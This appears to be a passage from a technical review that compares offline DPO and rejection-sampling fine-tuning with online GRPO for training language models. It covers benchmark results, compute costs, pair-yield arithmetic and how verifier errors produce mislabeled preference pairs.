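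The advantage on GSM8K also depended on model size. With 0.5 billion parameters, DPO led 34.0% to 32.5%. Li had no online results at 3 or 7 billion parameters. The offline methods ranked similarly at 1.5 and 3 billion, but at 7 billion SimPO rose from last to first, and fine-tuning on reference solutions fell from first to last. All methods used the same learning rate, and the DPO variants used their published settings. None of the other 19 variants significantly outperformed the original DPO, which is consistent with timing mattering more than small changes to the loss.

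### One draw of correct answers against GRPO

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared RFT with GRPO on a counting task with exact answers. In one problem, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the even ones, keep those divisible by 8, square them and reverse the digits of each square. The answer is the median of the results, 652 (the lower of the two middle values).

Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base with LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. One training set contained 100 easy prompts, and another contained 100 prompts of mixed difficulty. A third, called "curated", kept the 73 prompts from the mixed set that the base model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. These prompts would have given an initial GRPO group a training signal because some answers were correct and others were wrong.

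For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the base model, kept the correct ones and removed exact duplicates. GRPO sampled 64 new answers at each of 300 steps, or 19,200 in total. RFT sampled the same total for the easy and mixed prompts but only 14,016 for the curated ones. Chaudhry tuned RFT with a 27-run search but used one recipe from earlier work for GRPO, so poor tuning of RFT is unlikely to explain any lead GRPO had. With the tuning runs included, training RFT on the curated prompts took about as many GPU-hours as training GRPO.

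The table shows accuracy on 300 test problems, averaged over three training runs. The base model scored 67.3%.

| Training prompts | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Lead if truncation hurt only RFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 | 6.0 |
| Mixed | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Curated | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 | 7.8 |

The last column deals with answers that ran past the 4,352-token limit, which score zero. The GRPO models wrote longer answers. In the curated comparison, 7.6% of GRPO's test answers hit the limit, against 3.1% of RFT's. GRPO is still well ahead if all of RFT's truncated answers are counted as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong.

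On a second test with longer problems, 20% to 55% of the GRPO models' answers hit the length limit, too many to draw a firm conclusion. Chaudhry later doubled the limit for the models trained on curated prompts. GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one, even though some of its answers were still cut off. The original limit probably hid some of GRPO's advantage.

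RFT hardly improved on the base model, so nearly all of GRPO's lead over RFT comes from GRPO's own improvement on the base model. RFT's data selection may have limited its improvement. Hard prompts made up about a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers in the training data. On the hard test problems, the RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, compared with 29.0% for the base model and 40.7% to 58.0% for the GRPO models. Capping the number of answers per prompt would have given the hard prompts more influence, but Chaudhry did not test this.

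Before training, Chaudhry predicted that restricting RFT to the curated prompts would recover most of GRPO's advantage. Instead, RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated prompts than with the mixed set. Running the same model on another machine could change its score by 2.3 points, which is close to that difference, so curation may not have hurt. But it clearly did not help, which counts against the idea that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from choosing informative prompts.

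Repeated sampling explained part of GRPO's lead over RFT. In another experiment, Chaudhry split RFT on the curated prompts into three rounds, with 64 answers per prompt in each, and used the latest model to generate answers for the second and third rounds. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. However, the three-round version also trained on more correct answers and took more update steps, and its gain is not much larger than the variation between machines. The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences, including GRPO's use of failed answers, its far more frequent sampling and its higher learning rate.

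Two control runs tested whether GRPO needed the verifier at all. They used the mixed prompts and the same recipe, but different rewards:

- a random reward lowered accuracy to 47.7%;
- a reward for stating an explicit final answer, right or wrong, gave 63.7%;
- the normal correctness reward, with the same random seed, gave 78.7%.

The gain therefore depends on checking correctness, although Chaudhry ran each control only once. These scores come from answers generated by taking the model's most likely token at each step. When answers were sampled randomly instead, the format reward raised accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than any single-round RFT run did. Better formatting alone can be mistaken for better reasoning when a test uses sampled answers.

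The experiment didn't test preference pairs, because RFT discards incorrect answers, so we don't know whether DPO would have closed the gap using the same 14,016 answers. All 73 curated prompts had both correct and incorrect answers, so a DPO run could have used every prompt without new sampling. That run would also have helped separate the value of incorrect answers from the value of new ones.

### Filtered fine-tuning with repeated sampling

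*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found almost no gap between GRPO and training on correct answers alone. Its version of RFT, called RAFT, samples from the current policy at every iteration, so it is online or close to it. RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio and clipping. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
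|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |

These results are compatible with Chaudhry's, since training on correct answers worked nearly as well as GRPO when the answers kept coming from the latest policy, but did poorly when they all came from the base model. Xiong and colleagues also drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry used at most 100, so the small gap they found between the two methods could come from the wider choice of prompts as well as from the newer samples. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that repeated filtered fine-tuning performs about as well as GRPO on GSM8K and an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, but that method uses both correct and incorrect samples.

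Failed answers still made a difference later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO eventually overtook it. The entropy of RAFT++'s predictions had fallen quickly as the policy concentrated on fewer ways of answering. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training against failures helps preserve variety, which lets the policy keep finding new solutions. Loosening the upper clipping limit slowed the loss of entropy and also improved RAFT++ later in training.

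The team tested Reinforce, a basic policy-gradient method, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. When every answer to a prompt is wrong, Reinforce trains the model against all of them without training it toward any answer. Removing such prompts, which GRPO already ignores, improved training more than any other single change.

This fits the arithmetic of the one-sided step, in which lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of the correct one. It is also a reason to be cautious about using KTO on prompts with only failed responses. The evidence is indirect because Reinforce's push does not fade as KTO's does, and because the experiment used new samples.

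In Xiong and colleagues' experiments, iterative DPO scored 7.5 points below GRPO, although it also trained on newly sampled answers. This is harder to reconcile with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that online DPO matches GRPO. Xiong and colleagues report tuning every method, but they ran iterative DPO with a different codebase. Differences in implementation or in how often iterative DPO sampled new answers could explain the gap. Lanchantin and colleagues' finding therefore needs repeating with other models and training code.

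### A research agent trained offline

Online training is especially expensive for research agents, because every attempt can require many live web searches. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent without an online stage. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories (full records of an agent's reasoning, searches and page visits). The fine-tuned model then made several attempts at each task, and a judge model scored them. For DPO, they paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

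Zhou and colleagues conclude that online reinforcement learning is not necessary for a strong research agent, and describe OffSeeker as competitive with online-trained systems of about 30 billion parameters. How well that claim holds depends on which systems OffSeeker is compared with. The table gives success rates in percent for OffSeeker and some of the online systems in the paper. BrowseComp and its Chinese version, BrowseComp-ZH, test how well a system finds obscure facts on the web, and the other two benchmarks cover a wider range of research questions.

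| Agent | Training | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | Fine-tuning | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 48.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B | Then offline DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 49.0 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Online reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 53.0 |
| DeepDive-9B | Fine-tuning | – | 15.7 | 5.6 | 35.0 |
| DeepDive-9B | Then online reinforcement learning | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | 38.0 |
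| WebSailor-32B | Online reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | 53.3 |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Fine-tuning | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | Then online reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | – |

OffSeeker beats WebSailor-32B on both versions of BrowseComp, but the newer WebSailor-v2 scores far higher. Among agents of OffSeeker's size, WebExplorer-8B wins on three of the paper's six benchmarks and OffSeeker wins on the other three. These systems differ in their starting models and data as well as their training methods, so comparing their scores does not isolate the effect of online training.

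Each agent's gain over its own fine-tuned version is more informative. Offline DPO improved OffSeeker by 1.0 to 3.9 points across the six benchmarks. The largest gain, on GAIA, is four more correct answers out of 103. Online training improved WebSailor-v2 by 6.7 to 15.8 points on the four benchmarks with results for both versions, but changed DeepDive's scores by between −0.6 and 3.0 points. The gain from an online stage can therefore range from almost nothing to much more than OffSeeker gained from DPO.

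Most of OffSeeker's performance was already present after fine-tuning. The study shows that offline data alone can produce a useful 8B research agent, but it doesn't show what online training would have added to that agent. Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO for 50 steps on a fine-tuned 8B model, mainly to measure cost, and left the result out of their main comparison.

OffSeeker's pipeline filtered the fine-tuning trajectories through five successive checks, for tool errors, format errors, unsuitable length, wrong answers and poor overall quality. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor CRAFT's developers turned their discarded samples into DPO pairs.

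### The studies side by side

None of these studies used labels showing which filter stage rejected a sample to build or weight preference pairs. Their labels record whether an answer was correct or how highly a reward model or judge scored it. The gaps below between offline and online training therefore apply to offline training in general, and pairs grouped by filter stage might do better or worse.

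| Study | Design | Result | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Offline, semi-online and online DPO, plus online GRPO, from one 8B model | Online DPO led offline DPO by 5.0 points on Math500 and 29.9 on AlpacaEval; online DPO and GRPO were similar | One starting model; no offline GRPO; reference updates differed in mathematics |
| *Apertus 1.5* | Offline and online DPO with separate tuning, at 8B and 70B | Online led by 0.6 to 1.2 points at 8B; offline led by 0.6 at 70B | Offline answers came from 24 other models, many of them stronger |
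| Li | Offline DPO and online GRPO in shared code | Online led by 8.9 points on GSM8K and 0.1 on MATH at 1.5B | Shared learning rate; formatting affected scores; no online runs above 1.5B |
| Chaudhry | RFT from one draw of answers against GRPO, on the same prompts | GRPO led by 8.4 to 10.9 points; three rounds of sampling recovered about 30% of the largest gap | One synthetic task; no training on failures in RFT; truncated answers |
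| Xiong and colleagues | RFT with repeated sampling against GRPO | GRPO led the improved RFT by 0.2 and 0.8 points | Both methods were online; iterative DPO used different code |
| Zhou and colleagues | Fine-tuning and offline DPO against other teams' research agents | DPO added 1.0 to 3.9 points; results against online agents were mixed | No matched online run; different models and data |

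## How much new sampling is enough?

Several schedules lie between one fixed dataset and new samples at every update. A developer can refresh the samples at regular intervals, as in the semi-online runs of Lanchantin and colleagues, which nearly matched fully online training. The developer can also run DPO in rounds, each on a full new set of pairs from the latest model, or run online reinforcement learning briefly, sample once from the result, and finish training offline.

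### Repeated rounds of DPO

The model trained in one round generates the answers for the next. It usually also becomes the next reference model, and *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that this changes the objective each time. If noisy labels distort the policy, movement is measured from that distorted policy in the next round, and the error carries over.

The formula for the best policy shows how resetting the reference loosens the KL penalty. If every round reaches its optimum under the same reward $r$, each one multiplies the previous policy by $e^{r/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

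$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

$T$ rounds with $\beta$ would give the same policy as a single round with $\beta/T$. In the divisor problem, where the starting model passes one time in eight, the pass rate at $\beta=1$ would rise to 28% after one round, 51% after two and 74% after three.

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, ran six rounds of DPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. Each pair contrasted a correct and an incorrect answer to the same problem. Accuracy had almost stopped rising after three rounds, so they raised the sampling temperature, which makes answers more varied, from 0.7 to 1.0 for rounds four and five and to 1.2 for round six. The higher temperatures improved accuracy further.

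The table compares the result with two models that other teams trained by online reinforcement learning from the same starting model, also on 8,000 MATH problems. The GPU-hours are calculated from the reported hardware and times.

| Model | Average of five benchmarks | Average without AMC23 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.0 | 30.6 | – |
| Six rounds of DPO | 48.2 | 43.4 | 72–84 (A800) |
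| SimpleRL-Zero | 46.9 | 43.6 | about 1,150 (H100) |
| PURE-VR | 47.7 | 44.6 | about 190 (A100) |

Six rounds of DPO performed about as well as these models with much less compute, although DPO's small lead comes entirely from AMC23, a test with 40 problems. A later SimpleRL release averaged 48.7. None of these are matched runs. When Xiong and colleagues trained this same model with both methods, iterative DPO scored 7.5 points below GRPO.

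The starting model also matters a lot. In a separate test, one round of DPO raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 64.2% to 74.2% on MATH-500 but lowered Llama 3.1 8B from 21.6% to 20.0%. Tu and colleagues expect DPO to fall behind in longer training because it explores too little to keep improving.

### A short online phase before offline training

Verma and Ravindran (2026), in *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, sample for the offline stage only once, but from a policy that has already had some online training. Their pipeline, G2D, has three stages:

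1. Run GRPO on the starting model for $K$ steps, with two answers per prompt and an answer checker as the reward.
2. Freeze the resulting policy and draw eight answers to each of 1,500 MATH training problems at a temperature of 1.3. For every problem with both correct and incorrect answers, pick one of each at random.
3. Discard the GRPO-trained policy, and train a fresh copy of the starting model on the pairs with DPO for three epochs.

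Every final model starts from the same weights, so any difference between values of $K$ comes from the pairs. With $K=0$, the method is ordinary offline DPO. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, averaged over five random seeds, and approximate hours on one A100 GPU.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | GPU-hours | Llama-3.1-8B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.1 | – | 45.8 | – |
| Offline DPO ($K=0$) | 56.2 | 2.2 | 47.1 | 2.6 |
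| G2D, $K=150$ | 62.4 | 3.8 | 46.4 | 4.5 |
| G2D, $K=300$ | 59.2 | 7.0 | 47.4 | 7.8 |
| G2D, $K=500$ | 58.5 | 10.4 | 49.4 | 11.4 |
| G2D, $K=700$ | 56.4 | 14.5 | 49.2 | 16.8 |
| G2D, $K=1000$ | 57.6 | 20.8 | 47.9 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, 1,000 steps, two answers per prompt | 51.6 | 26.6 | 46.1 | 27.2 |
| GRPO, 1,000 steps, four answers per prompt | 53.2 | 52.2 | 47.5 | 54.2 |

For Qwen, 150 steps of warm-up added 6.2 points to offline DPO and took 1.6 more GPU-hours. The resulting model beat the main GRPO baseline by 10.8 points in a seventh of the time. For Llama, the same warm-up lowered accuracy slightly, but the best setting, $K=500$, added 2.3 points.

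The comparison with GRPO is less informative than it looks because the baseline was weak. With two answers per prompt, GRPO gets a signal only when one passes and the other fails, which happens at most half the time at any pass rate. The GRPO runs also cut answers off at 384 tokens, so a correct solution that needed more space earned no reward. Of the Llama outputs that lacked a final answer in the required format, about 52% had been cut off mid-reasoning. The DPO pairs came from answers of up to 512 tokens for Qwen and 896 for Llama, so their labels were more reliable. Verma and Ravindran consider the short limit a likely reason for GRPO's poor results, and say the experiment does not settle how offline training compares with a well-tuned online run.

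The starting scores also raise doubt, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 49.1% on MATH-500 here but 76.4% in Tu and colleagues' paper. The two papers' scores are close on the easier GSM8K problems (90.9% and 92.4%). A short output limit or a strict answer format at test time would produce this pattern, since harder problems need longer solutions. If that is the cause, some of the gain from DPO may come from learning to finish in the expected form, which the model could already have done with a longer output limit.

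The compute figures also need care. G2D with $K=1000$ reportedly took 20.8 GPU-hours, less than the 26.6 listed for the 1,000 GRPO steps it contains. Most of the saving also seems to come from something other than drawing fewer samples. The listed settings imply 16 answers per GRPO step, or 16,000 in a full run, while G2D with $K=150$ would draw about 14,400 (2,400 during the warm-up and 12,000 afterwards). Generating answers in bulk from a frozen model is probably much faster than generating 16 at a time and updating the model after each batch.

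### Why a longer warm-up did not keep helping

Verma and Ravindran attribute the peak to how informative the pairs are. On their account, a short warm-up increases the number of prompts on which the policy succeeds about half the time. With more training, the policy solves many of those prompts every time, so they drop out of the data, leaving hard prompts that the policy solves only occasionally.

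They measure this in two ways, using only prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. The first is the middle-band fraction, the share of these prompts with three, four or five correct answers out of eight. The second is the average binary entropy, $-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers for each prompt. It peaks at 1 when half are correct.

| Warm-up steps | Prompts that give a pair | Mean entropy | Middle-band fraction | MATH-500 after DPO |
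|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.2% | 0.761 | 33.9% | 56.2 |
| 150 | 46.1% | 0.770 | 36.3% | 62.4 |
| 300 | 46.2% | 0.756 | 32.8% | 59.2 |
| 500 | 46.8% | 0.756 | 33.5% | 58.5 |
| 700 | 46.4% | 0.765 | 34.9% | 56.4 |
| 1000 | 45.3% | 0.751 | 32.9% | 57.6 |

The number of pairs cannot be the explanation, since it hardly changed. Cutting the $K=0$ dataset from 708 pairs to 680 also lowered performance by only 0.6 points.

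The case for informativeness is much weaker. The paper reports correlations with final accuracy of 0.021 for the share of prompts that give a pair, 0.253 for entropy and 0.366 for the middle-band fraction. Recalculating them from the table gives −0.30, 0.40 and 0.49. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The positive values also depend on one run, $K=150$. Without it, the correlation becomes −0.63 for entropy and −0.75 for the middle band. The run with $K=700$ had the second-highest value on both measures and almost the lowest accuracy.

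The differences in the measures are also small. With about 700 prompts, the sampling error of the middle-band fraction is roughly 1.8 points, so the rise from 33.9% to 36.3% could be chance. It is also unclear why middle-band prompts would be more useful for DPO training. Each prompt supplies one pair, whether one or four of its eight answers are correct, and DPO gives all pairs the same initial weight. A direct test would use a single frozen policy to compare equal numbers of pairs from prompts with different pass rates.

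The paper offers another explanation for Llama. Before any warm-up, the answer checker could not parse about 30% of Llama's answers, so some correct solutions became rejected responses. Warm-up taught the model the required format, which made the labels more accurate. This would explain why Llama needed more steps than Qwen, and it suggests that a fix that takes less compute, such as a better answer parser, might replace part of the warm-up.

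### How many samples it takes to get a pair

Whether a prompt gives a pair depends on its pass rate $p$ and the number of samples $n$. All $n$ samples pass with probability $p^n$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one acceptance and one rejection is

$$1-p^n-(1-p)^n.$$

At CRAFT's overall pass rate of 15.1%, eight samples give a pair about 73% of the time.

| Pass rate | 2 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
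|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 7.7% | 47% |
| 15.1% | 25.6% | 73% | >99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.2% | >99.9% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 34% | 96% |

The 73% figure holds only if every prompt is equally hard. The formula is concave in $p$, so any spread in difficulty around the same average lowers the share of prompts that give a pair. Suppose 70% of prompts have a pass rate of 1% and the other 30% have a pass rate of 48%. The average is still 15.1%, but only 35% of prompts give a pair. In the extreme case, where the policy always solves 15.1% of prompts and never solves the rest, no prompt gives a pair.

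Real prompts are closer to the extreme case than one might expect. On Level 5, the hardest level of MATH, Verma and Ravindran measured a pass rate of 20.9%. At that rate, the formula gives a yield of 85%, but only 24% of the problems produced a pair. At Levels 3 and 4, the formula gives 98% and 99%, but the measured yields were 27% and 29%. The yields were low because the eight answers to most problems were all right or all wrong.

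They recommend choosing problems with pass rates of 30% to 60%, and report that replacing Level 5 problems with Level 2 problems raised the yield from 26% to 47%. Something besides difficulty probably changed too, because all eight answers were correct for only 19% of problems in the new set, which contains Levels 2, 3 and 4, compared with 48% of Level 3 problems and 32% of Level 4 problems. The sampling temperature could be the cause, since raising it from 0.8 to 1.3 in another test increased the yield by almost the same amount, from 23% to 47%.

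The formula also shows when samples from the newly trained policy help more than extra samples from the old one. For a hard prompt, the yield is roughly $np$, so doubling the pass rate helps as much as doubling the number of samples. If training raises a prompt's pass rate from 1% to 5%, eight new samples have a 34% chance of giving a pair, and the old policy would need 41 samples for the same chance. On an easy prompt, further training lowers the yield, which falls from 99% to 34% as the pass rate rises from 50% to 95%.

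A fixed number of samples per prompt is wasteful when difficulty varies this much. If the developer instead samples each prompt until it has both a pass and a fail, the average number of draws is $1/p+1/(1-p)-1$, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, 6.8 at 15.1% and 100 at 1%. A cap on the number of draws keeps the hardest prompts from using up the available samples.

### When an online phase adds little

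Some policies produce samples that provide little signal for online training. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to diagnose faults in simulated model-training jobs. A program graded each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. They fine-tuned the model on 1,200 correct answers, then ran GRPO for 60 steps with eight samples per prompt.

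| Training | Hard tasks | Tasks with unfamiliar wording and variants |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

In the categories Sagtani and Garg chose in advance for their main test, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100 on the hard tasks (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on the unfamiliar tasks (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68).

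The proposed reason is that the remaining errors were systematic. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks it had not mastered, the fine-tuned model got the same score in all three test attempts. Neither GRPO nor DPO can learn from a task whose sampled answers all score the same.

However, the experiment covered only one model and one training run, at a low learning rate. GRPO barely improved the untrained model either, so 60 steps may have been too few. The demonstrations were also perfect, which few developers can obtain. The result is a good reason to compare an online stage with the fine-tuned model it starts from, but it does not show what a longer run would add.

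In *Ada-RS*, too, refreshing the samples made little difference to accuracy. The task was to call shopping tools correctly without unnecessary reasoning. DPO on pairs sampled once and an online GRPO variant produced similar accuracy and answer length, although the online model skipped its reasoning more often.

### The cost of generating, checking and updating

Let $g$ be the cost of generating one sample, $v$ the cost of checking it, and $u$ the cost of one training pass over it. A run that generates $N$ samples and makes $M$ training passes over individual responses costs about

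$$N(g+v)+Mu.$$

Offline training on an existing filter log requires no new sampling, because the log already contains the samples. If a developer has to sample a new dataset just for DPO, the compute saving over online RL is smaller and depends on drawing fewer samples or generating them more efficiently.

Generation usually takes the most time. In a GRPO run timed in *SetGRPO* (2026), one step took 82 seconds, of which generation took 48, grading 18 and everything else 16. According to *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025), generation is slow because it produces one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, while a training pass handles all the tokens of an answer in parallel and uses the processor fully.

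Long answers widen the gap. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the Allen Institute for AI's open reasoning models wrote answers averaging more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, each batch took 1,000 seconds to generate and 125 seconds to train on. They estimate that generation used about 5 times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for the 7-billion one. Skipping generation would therefore have saved about 83% of the compute for the larger model and 93% for the smaller one.

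Better engineering can reduce the time sampling takes. The team sped up generation more than threefold, mainly by sending new weights to the generating machines without stopping them, so a single answer could begin under one version of the policy and end under the next. Comparisons of offline and online compute therefore depend on the software as well as the method.

Checking can also take a lot of compute if it requires a judge model. For online DPO, *Apertus 1.5* used 8 of 24 machines for judging when training the 8-billion-parameter model and 16 of 144 for the 70-billion-parameter model. So that judging could keep up with training, the developers used a much smaller judge than in the offline stage and scored only helpfulness instead of four qualities.

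The amounts of sampling, judging and training a method needs do not rise and fall together, so a single total can hide how much of each it requires. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the three separately. In its experiments, one method needed 320,000 pairwise judgements and another needed 600,000. That difference would matter far more with human judges than with a program that takes little compute.

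### Where released models put each stage

Developers of open models mostly combine offline and online stages instead of choosing between them, and they disagree about the order.

| Model | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Fine-tuning, offline DPO, online reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B | Fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, online DPO, a short stage based on written principles |
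| Apertus 1.5, 70B | Fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |
| Ministral 3, chat version | Fine-tuning, online DPO |
| Ministral 3, reasoning version | Fine-tuning, GRPO, online DPO |
| Limite 1B | Training on another model's outputs, DPO, two reinforcement-learning runs, fine-tuning, a third reinforcement-learning run |

Olmo 3 offers the best evidence for running offline DPO before online reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without each stage, and averaged the scores on ten benchmarks.

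| Training | Average |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| Fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

DPO raised scores more than 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning did, and the two together worked best. After DPO, the model was more likely to solve a competition problem at least once in up to 32 attempts. By the pair-yield formula, every answer fails on fewer hard prompts, which would give reinforcement learning more prompts to learn from. The scores come from single runs, and the team did not test DPO after reinforcement learning.

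A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote every chosen response for this stage and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote every rejected response, so none of the pairs came from a filter log. In a related test, further fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The gain therefore depended on the rejected responses, even though a much weaker model wrote them.

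Reinforcement learning took much more compute than DPO training for the larger Olmo model. Each DPO job used 64 GPUs, and a complete search over learning rates took about 18 hours. The first reinforcement-learning run lasted about five days, and the team later extended it by 21 days on 224 GPUs. The DPO figures don't include the compute used to generate the preference pairs.

Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Ministral 3*, found that Mistral's reasoning models were good at hard problems but weaker in conversation, so they added online DPO after GRPO as the last training stage. For each prompt, the current policy generates two answers and a reward model compares them, but an answer stuck in an endless loop loses automatically. Chat scores rose substantially for the two larger models. The smallest improved little on public benchmarks but did better in Mistral's own human evaluations.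 Liu and colleagues report that online DPO aligned the models with human preferences much better than offline DPO did, and that it was especially useful against endless loops.

The two orders suit different goals. Olmo 3 uses DPO to strengthen reasoning before reinforcement learning, while Ministral 3 and *Apertus 1.5* use it to improve general answer quality after training against verifiers. A later stage can also reverse some of an earlier stage's gains. In the 32-billion-parameter chat version of Olmo 3, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7. Reinforcement learning then lowered that score to 59.8 while raising accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 23.3% to 57.9%.

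Even stages that developers call reinforcement learning vary in how fresh their samples are. In its first run, *Limite 1B* (2026) averaged 19 updates on samples from each version of the policy, to test whether heavy reuse and a high learning rate would bring quick gains. To make training more stable, the developers doubled the training batch size for the second run, which meant fewer updates per version.

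Some pipelines reuse samples from online runs in offline training. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes adding successful answers from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs to the fine-tuning data. This resembles G2D, except that Solar Open keeps only the accepted answers. *EngGPT2* (2026), an Italian and English model, uses a simpler combination of fine-tuning, preference training and averaging the weights of several models.

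## What happens when a filter stage makes mistakes?

In every schedule, from one fixed dataset to new samples at each update, the labels come from the filter's checks, and these checks make mistakes. A bad sample that passes a check (a false acceptance) can become the chosen response in a preference pair, and a good sample that a check discards (a false rejection) can become the rejected response.

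### From wrong verdicts to wrong pairs

Suppose a policy generates 1,000 samples, of which 400 are good. A filter discards 10% of the good samples and passes 20% of the bad ones.

| | Good | Bad | Share with the wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 360 | 120 | 25% |
| Discarded | 40 | 480 | 7.7% |

Pairing accepted and discarded samples at random gives four kinds of pair:

| Chosen | Rejected | Share of pairs |
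|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | 69.2% |
| Bad | Bad | 23.1% |
| Good | Good | 5.8% |
| Bad | Good | 1.9% |

The check misjudges 16% of samples, but 31% of the pairs are wrong because each pair depends on two verdicts.

Reversed pairs, in which a bad response is labeled as better than a good one, do the most damage per pair. Lin (2026) points out in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad* that the first DPO update on a reversed pair is the exact opposite of the update on the correctly ordered pair. Later in training, when the good response's implied reward exceeds the bad one's by $u$, DPO gives the reversed pair $e^u$ times the weight of the correctly ordered one. In the example, if the pairs are otherwise alike, reversed pairs cancel about 3% of the update from correct pairs at the start and about 21% when $u$ reaches 2.

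Pairs of two bad responses are twelve times as common as reversed pairs. Such a pair may still be useful if the chosen response is the better of the two, but training on it also makes the model more likely to make an error that the check missed. Pairs of two good responses resemble the pairs of two refusals that lowered the refusal rate in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

False rejections harm RFT less than they harm DPO and GRPO. RFT trains on all 480 accepted samples, a quarter of them bad, but it just leaves out the 40 good samples that the filter rejected, whereas DPO and GRPO lower the probability of those 40.

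In real data, both samples in a pair come from the same prompt, so the mix of errors depends on the prompt's difficulty. If only 5% of the samples for a prompt are good, 81% of those the same check accepts are bad, and only 19% of the pairs are right, meaning that the accepted sample is good and the rejected one is bad. If 90% are good, 53% of the rejected samples are good, and 46% of the pairs are right. A lone accepted sample on a hard prompt is therefore suspect, yet GRPO gives a lone success its largest weight.

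### Different checks make different errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors. They concluded that whether a check mostly accepts bad samples or rejects good ones depends on what it tests and who built it. The table gives some of the measurements they collected.

| Check | More common error | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | False rejection | 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances on MATH-500 |
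| Original unit tests for MBPP | False acceptance | Passed 15.3% of the samples that a larger set of tests rejected, though only about half of those were really wrong |
| Unit tests written by a language model | False rejection | 61.9% of the tests for software repairs were defective and rejected the reference solution |
| Judge model | False acceptance | 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500 |
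| Reward model used as a check | False rejection | 2.0% false acceptances and 39.2% false rejections |

The stages of a cascade can therefore have opposite biases, which a single error rate for the whole cascade does not show. Error rates also vary within a stage. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that rule-based mathematics checkers reject 14% of correct answers on average, mostly answers in unusual forms. One judge model in the survey, working without reference answers, rejected 0.6% of correct answers on the easiest quarter of problems and 49% on the hardest quarter, where correct answers are scarcest.

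### Correct answers that a checker cannot parse

An answer checker can fail while extracting or parsing an answer, before comparing it with the reference. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict checker with gpt-5.5, a strong judge model, on 997 responses. The checker takes the last boxed answer in a response, parses it, and tests whether it equals the reference answer. The judge accepted 127 responses that the checker rejected, and rejected only one that the checker accepted.

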